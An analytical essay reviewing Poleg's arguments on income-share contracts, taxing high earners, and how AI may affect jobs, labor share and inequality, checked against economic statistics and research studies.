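In *The Ponzi Career* (2021), Poleg proposes that people share the risk of their careers by selling part of their future income. His first example is David Bowie, who in 1997 sold $55 million of bonds backed by royalties from his songs. When online file sharing cut album sales, the rating agency Moody's downgraded the bonds from its top grade to just above junk. Investors still got all their money back in 2007. Bowie had passed much of his risk to Prudential, an insurance company with many other investments.

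Poleg also describes Lambda School, a coding school that charged nothing upfront and took 17% of graduates' salaries for two years if they earned more than $50,000. A more extreme case is Alex Masmej, a young French entrepreneur who in 2020 offered $20,000 worth of digital tokens that entitled buyers to 15% of his income for three years, up to $100,000. He later let them vote on choices such as whether he should eat meat.

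These contracts are a poor fit for the economy Poleg describes because they limit the payout from a big win. Lambda School's fee stopped at $30,000, so a graduate who became a millionaire paid no more than one earning about $88,000. Masmej's buyers could get back at most five times their money. If people who fell short of that limit paid nothing, one in five would have to reach it for investors to break even. If only 1% of careers succeeded spectacularly, investors in a pool of these contracts would lose 95% of their money.

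Removing the limit would create other problems. The economist Robin Hanson, who defends the idea in *Hating On Personal Equity*, admits that the people who sell shares in themselves may be those who expect to earn least, and that they have less reason to work afterwards. He thinks the benefits could still outweigh these problems, because investors would pay for training that people can't afford and would have a reason to give good advice.

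Poleg's title refers to what happens when buyers can resell their tokens. They then have a reason to promote the person, and the price can rise regardless of what that person earns. Poleg concludes that "every career becomes a pyramid scheme". He seems half amused by this, but it undermines his purpose, because a fan who owns one person's tokens takes a concentrated risk, and the last buyers lose when no new ones arrive.

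Poleg reports that the economist Tyler Cowen shared the essay on his blog and that it reached the top of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, though this doesn't show that readers agreed with it. Sandofsky writes in *Fast Crimes at Lambda School* that Lambda School went from the most fashionable start-up in Silicon Valley to a pariah in under two years, cut its staff from hundreds to dozens and changed its name. He blames malfeasance and incompetence, so the school's failure is weak evidence about income sharing in general.

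### Taxing the winners

A government can pool risks better than token buyers can, because people who expect to do well can't opt out. In *Thinking Fast and Slopes*, Poleg calls for safety nets that let everyone experiment without fear of hunger or homelessness, since one success can pay for the failures.

In *It's Time to Rethink Inequality*, Poleg argues for a broader programme. He says governments should stop trying to make everyone equally productive and stop supporting outdated industries. They should encourage a few people to produce far more than others, tax their success heavily and use the money to give everyone good housing, education and healthcare. He also wants more innovation to make all three cheaper.

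The betting example shows how this could work. If 100 people each stake one year's pay and one of them wins 200 years' pay, a 50% tax on the win would raise enough to refund every stake. But the tax would leave the winner with 100 years' pay, so with a 1% chance of winning, the bet would only break even on average before the refund. Most people would take it only if they could count on the refund, so Poleg's high taxes depend on his safety net. A general safety net would cost more because it would also have to support people who never took a risk.

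Poleg himself raises the main objection, that very productive people may turn their economic power into political power and "undermine the whole system". To guard against this, he proposes limiting the government's ability to make arbitrary decisions, so that rich people have less to gain from influencing it. He also proposes putting a large share of the tax revenue into an independent public fund that invests for the long term, as Norway does with its oil money.

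Limiting arbitrary decisions would make it harder to buy a contract or an exemption, but it would do less about general laws, which can also favour the rich. A low tax on capital gains applies to everyone, for example, but it saves a billionaire millions and a nurse far less. Equal consumption doesn't help much either, because political influence comes from the wealth people don't consume.

An independent fund protects money the government has already collected, but the winners could fight the tax before it raises any. Norway had an easier task because the state owned the oil and an oil field, unlike a software founder, can't move abroad. Norway's parliament can also change the fund's rules, so the fund's independence depends on politicians' willingness to leave it alone.

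Poleg could reply that if the winners keep changing, none of them will have long to build political power. But people who expect to lose their place have a strong reason to use politics to keep it.

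## What AI changes in the argument

Taxing star workers depends on such workers existing. Poleg's earlier essays assumed they would, because technology let the best people sell their work to more customers. In *Who Will Get Canned in 2026?*, from December 2025, he writes that scalability is becoming "a secondary concern" because AI increasingly does the work itself.

### From recorded music to automated work

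Poleg's example is the musicians who accompanied silent films. In 1927, about 24,000 of them worked in theatres in the US and Canada. By 1930, after sound films arrived, about 7,200 of them, or 30%, had lost their jobs. Unemployment among musicians reached 50 to 75% in cities such as New York and Cincinnati. Their union spent the equivalent of $10 million on a campaign against "canned music", and its president predicted that the public would not always accept it. Most of the audience didn't mind soundtracks, even though they never equalled a live orchestra.

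Some of the 7,200 may have lost their jobs because of the Depression, which began in 1929, but sound eliminated the occupation in the end. Poleg expects AI to do something similar. AI doesn't have to match a human professional if customers are happy with something cheaper. He thinks there will eventually be a canned version of anything people can do, and that human work will become a premium experience for those who want it, as live music is now.

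The example fits his older argument better than his new one, because AI removes the need for anyone to perform. A union advertisement complained that 300 musicians in Hollywood supplied the music for thousands of theatres. Their performances suddenly reached a mass audience, which is Rosen's superstar effect.

Suppose 100 theatres each pay a pianist $100 a week. The table shows what could happen to that $10,000, ignoring the cost of making the recordings or running the software.

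| How theatres get their music | Pianists receive | Owner of the recording or software receives | Theatres save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live pianists | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |
| One pianist's recording, $20 per theatre | $1,000 | $1,000 | $8,000 |
| AI from a single supplier, $20 per theatre | $0 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| AI from many competing suppliers, $2 per theatre | $0 | $200 | $9,800 |

The recording makes one pianist ten times richer and puts 99 out of work, so income is concentrated in one worker. With AI there is no star pianist, and whatever the theatres still pay goes to the owners of the software. But the owners get rich only if they face little competition. Otherwise most of the gain goes to the theatres, or to their audiences through cheaper tickets.

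By Poleg's standard, AI is already good enough to replace a lot of professional work. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes an OpenAI test with tasks written and graded by professionals who have 14 years of experience on average. On 220 of these tasks, the judges rated the answers of GPT-5.4, a model released in March 2026, as good as or better than a human's 83% of the time.

### Will scarce energy protect jobs?

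Seven months before the essay on canned music, Poleg predicted almost the opposite. In *AI Is Too Busy To Take Your Job* (May 2025), he argues that advanced AI needs so much electricity and computing power that society will save it for tasks such as missile defence and vaccine development. Using it to sort emails would waste energy that could have decided a battle or a trade. He expects people to keep their jobs and even take back work that software does now. Under what he calls "Poleg's Paradox", AI leaves more work for everyone else as it becomes more powerful.

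Even if old, weak models could sort the emails cheaply, Poleg argues, they would still use energy that could be put to better use elsewhere. He made a less cheerful version of this argument earlier, in *The Irony of Automation*, where software takes over the creative work and people do the low-value jobs because the software is in use elsewhere.

Both essays rely on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by focusing on what they do best. Suppose an hour of computing can produce $1,000 worth of cyber defence or process 100 invoices, while a clerk can process 10 invoices an hour and knows nothing about cyber defence. Using the computer for invoices gives up $10 worth of defence per invoice, so a clerk who earns less than $100 an hour is cheaper.

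But if computing becomes so plentiful that an extra hour is worth only $10, each invoice costs 10 cents and the clerk can charge at most $1 an hour. Better software has a similar effect. If the computer can process 1,000 invoices an hour, the clerk's limit falls to $10 an hour even if the value of computing hasn't fallen. Comparative advantage ensures that the clerk has useful work to do, but not that it pays enough to live on.

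Poleg's argument therefore depends on computing staying scarce and ordinary tasks continuing to use a lot of it. The second condition looks doubtful, because the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen steeply. His case for the first is stronger. In November 2025 he wrote on the social network Bluesky that Google wanted to double its AI infrastructure every six months and that energy capacity could not keep up. Doubling at that rate for five years would mean a thousandfold increase, which no power grid could supply unless chips and models became far more efficient. But Tawil notes that the largest technology companies are funding data centers that will use more power than Los Angeles, so supply is growing too.

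Demand for computing might still exceed supply. Finance and war are Poleg's best examples because each side wants more computing than its rival, however much both already have. Vaccine research is a weaker example because, at some point, another laboratory would help more than additional computing.

Poleg wrote the essay with the help of two AI models, and he admits in a postscript that if AI can still help people write newsletters, "it's not yet too busy to take anyone's job". In the Keen On interview *AI Is Too Busy to Take Your Job*, he even imagines society taking electricity away from people who use Excel. He also gives a different reason for optimism. Nobody will know in advance who or what is valuable, so society will need as many people as possible to experiment. This reason follows much more naturally from his general thesis, but it leaves open who will pay the people whose experiments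 fail.

The energy argument is hard to reconcile with Poleg's account of the nonlinear economy, which begins with value moving from physical things to intangible ones. Unlike the seller of a song or an app, an AI company has to run its chips every time a customer asks a question, which makes it a little more like a soap factory. If energy becomes "the economy's ultimate currency", as Poleg writes, owning power stations and data centers will matter a great deal, and he will need to revise his starting point.

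### Growth without hiring

In *Welcome To The Jobless Boom* (February 2026), Poleg returns to the idea of an economy that needs fewer physical inputs. A jobless boom is a period in which output grows but employment barely does. Poleg wrote about this pattern in San Francisco for The Atlantic in 2024, when AI companies were thriving while offices stood empty. By 2026 he saw it across the whole country. He cites a Bloomberg article reporting that the US economy grew 2.7% in 2025 with hardly any new jobs, and concludes that output and employment will not reconnect, at least "not through the old mechanisms".

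The 2.7% growth figure now looks too high. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, gives annual rates of 0.1% for the first quarter of 2025, 4% for the second and 0.2% for the fourth. The third-quarter rate would have had to exceed 6%, rather than the reported 4.3%, for growth over the year to reach 2.7%.

Poleg's most striking evidence is a comparison of Google in 2004 with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He writes that Google needed 2,500 employees to produce $1 billion in annual revenue, while Anthropic has the same number of employees and a revenue run rate of $14 billion. That would be fourteen times the revenue per employee.

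Google actually took in about $3.2 billion in 2004 and had about 3,000 employees at the end of the year, or roughly $1.1 million per employee. Anthropic's figure of $5.6 million is about five times that, or about three times after adjusting for the roughly 70% rise in prices since 2004. Even this overstates the difference, because Anthropic's figure uses a run rate, which multiplies a recent month's sales by twelve, and a fast-growing company will have earned less than that over the past year.

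Revenue per employee also doesn't subtract what a company buys from others. If an AI company with $14 billion in sales and 2,500 employees spends a hypothetical $10 billion on computing, it adds only $4 billion to GDP, or $1.6 million per employee. The other $10 billion pays for chips, electricity and buildings, and for the people who make and run them. Google had large outside costs too, such as payments to websites that carried its advertisements. High revenue per employee is therefore partly the result of using other companies' workers and a lot of expensive machinery, rather than the new relationship between people and output that Poleg presents.

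2,500 people are a tiny part of a workforce of 170 million, so the national figures matter more. They appear to support Poleg more than they did in February. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts growth at an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter and 4.3% in the third. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), employers cut 6,000 jobs in November after adding an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year. That average amounts to about 800,000 jobs a year, or job growth of around half a percent.

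But unemployment fell from 4.5% to 4.0% in the year to November, when it should have risen if AI were pushing people out of work. The labor force also shrank by about a million people over that year, although yearly updates to the population estimates make that comparison rough. Some people may have stopped looking for work, which would hide job losses. Yet the number of people outside the labor force who want a job fell by 547,000 in November alone.

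Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) quotes another explanation from the economist Dean Baker. Employers can't add many workers if the number of workers isn't growing, and Baker says net immigration is close to zero. He says the 47,000 jobs a month employers added in the latest three months are therefore enough, by most estimates, to keep unemployment from rising.

Productivity, or output per hour of work, helps distinguish between the two explanations. Economic growth is roughly the sum of growth in productivity and growth in hours worked. If productivity rises by 2% a year and hours by 1%, the economy grows by about 3%. If hours stop growing, growth slows to 2% without any change in technology. Poleg's claim that the "production function itself has changed" therefore needs unusually fast productivity growth to support it.

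Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a fast annual rate for that quarter, and the government has since raised its estimate of output. But quarterly rates fluctuate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports an increase of 2.1% over the whole year to the third quarter, which is close to the average since the late 1940s. So far, a shortage of new workers explains the jobless boom at least as well as AI does.

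AI can also raise GDP before it replaces any workers, because building a data center counts as investment. The Bureau of Economic Analysis lists faster investment among the main reasons growth picked up in the third quarter. Growth that comes from building data centers still depends on physical inputs.

The figures on pay support Poleg's new argument better. The labor share, the part of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits, was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026) reports that this is the lowest level since records began in 1947, down from 63.9% in early 2000. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a different measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share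 of all domestic income, and reports that 2026 may be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

Inequality between workers can't explain a falling labor share, because a star engineer's salary still counts as labor income when it is ten times a colleague's. A falling labor share means that more of the total is going to owners, as in the example of AI from a single supplier. Profits rose by $384 billion in the second quarter and $206 billion in the third. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) found that hourly pay after inflation fell by 0.1% over the year to the second quarter.

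Still, most of the fall since 2000 came before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so AI can't have started it. AI may be speeding it up, but these totals don't distinguish its effect from those of other causes, such as weaker competition between companies.

### Does AI help weaker or stronger workers more?

AI may also change how people who keep their jobs compare with their colleagues. If software lets an average worker do nearly as well as someone in the 10X class, an employer has little reason to pay that person ten times the usual salary.

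Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents who received an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. The gains were largest for novices and small for the most experienced agents. Nicholas Otis and his co-authors found the reverse among small-business owners in Kenya who could ask an AI assistant for advice. Those who were already doing well improved, and those who were struggling did worse.

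Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, offer a model that can account for both results. It separates the skill of carrying out a task from the judgment needed to decide what to do. In its simplest version, a worker keeps improving a piece of work until she can't find anything else to improve. If she finds another improvement with probability γ each time, and each is worth *M* after subtracting the cost of her effort, the expected value of her work is

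*V* = γ*M*/(1 − γ)

Say Ivy has a γ of 0.8 and Joe has a γ of 0.75. Ivy can then expect to make four improvements and Joe three. Ivy is also much better at carrying out improvements, until a tool makes the two equally good at it.

| | Value of each improvement (Ivy / Joe) | Ivy's total | Joe's total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 10 / 4 | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| Early tool | 12 / 12 | 48 | 36 | 12 |
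| Better tool | 30 / 30 | 120 | 90 | 30 |

The early tool helps Joe more because it replaces a skill he lacks. After that, each improvement multiplies the effect of Ivy's better judgment, and the gap in output grows again, although Ivy still produces only a third more than Joe. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that studies that found AI narrows inequality may reflect this early stage.

Customer support fits the early stage well, since a novice mostly lacks practice in finding the right answer. A business owner has to decide which advice suits her shop, and a polished plan for the wrong product can leave her worse off. The model supports Poleg's case for a future elite, but that elite would consist of people who are reliably good at choosing what to do, whereas elsewhere he describes a lottery. The gap would also stop growing if AI supplied the judgment, and Agrawal and colleagues accept that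 generative AI already supplies some of it.

AI may lower a novice's pay even when it makes her better at her job. Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* compares two occupations that computers were expected to eliminate. Software took over the simple parts of accounting clerks' work, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and left the difficult problems. Their wages rose 39% over about four decades, while their employment fell 32%. For inventory clerks, software took over the difficult part, tracking stock and calculating prices, and left the counting and shelving. Almost anyone could then do the job, so employment rose 175% and wages fell 13%.

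Autor and Thompson find the same pattern across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. Where the remaining work required more expertise, wages rose and employment fell, and where it required less, the opposite happened. The expertise an occupation requires can also fall and later rise. Software first took over the skilled tasks in Amazon's warehouse jobs, but these jobs may become more technical, scarcer and better paid as robots take over the lifting.

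Poleg's story about the theatre musicians leaves out cases like the inventory clerks, where automation can create many modestly paid jobs. This outcome is neither a jobless boom nor a winner-takes-most market. Whether AI has this effect in a particular occupation depends on which tasks it automates first.

Studies of people who already have jobs also leave out those whom employers never hire. Tawil cites Stanford research from November 2025 that found employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers, while older workers' employment had held steady. Other researchers dispute how much AI has affected jobs. But the finding is compatible with the customer-support study. If an assistant lets a few novices do the work of many, employers can hire fewer novices even though those they hire catch up with senior colleagues faster.

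### More content and bigger hits

In entertainment, AI may strengthen the older mechanism, which concentrates income on a few creators. Shapiro (2026) estimates in *Pareto to Creato* that about 10% of titles from traditional media companies attract about 80% of the audience. Among independent creators on services such as YouTube, less than 1% of titles take 99% of consumption or revenue. To match these figures, a Pareto distribution would need an exponent of about 1.11 for traditional media and 1.002 for independent creators. The latter is almost as unequal as the formula allows.

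Shapiro attributes this to people copying each other's choices, as the visitors to Salganik's music site did. The more there is to choose from, the harder it is for people to judge quality for themselves, so they rely on recommendations and trending lists, which mostly reflect what is already popular. Generative AI adds to the supply. It also lets an independent creator make something that looks as expensive as a studio film, and audiences may then stop treating the two as different products. Shapiro expects studios to have fewer but bigger hits, more risk and worse returns, while top talent captures more of the value.

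AI probably supports this part of Poleg's thesis most directly, because more competitors and more copying make the success of any single release harder to predict. But uploads that nobody watches inflate the percentages, so they need the same caution as the streaming figures. Working musicians and film-makers will also be competing with software that can keep releasing work without earning an income.
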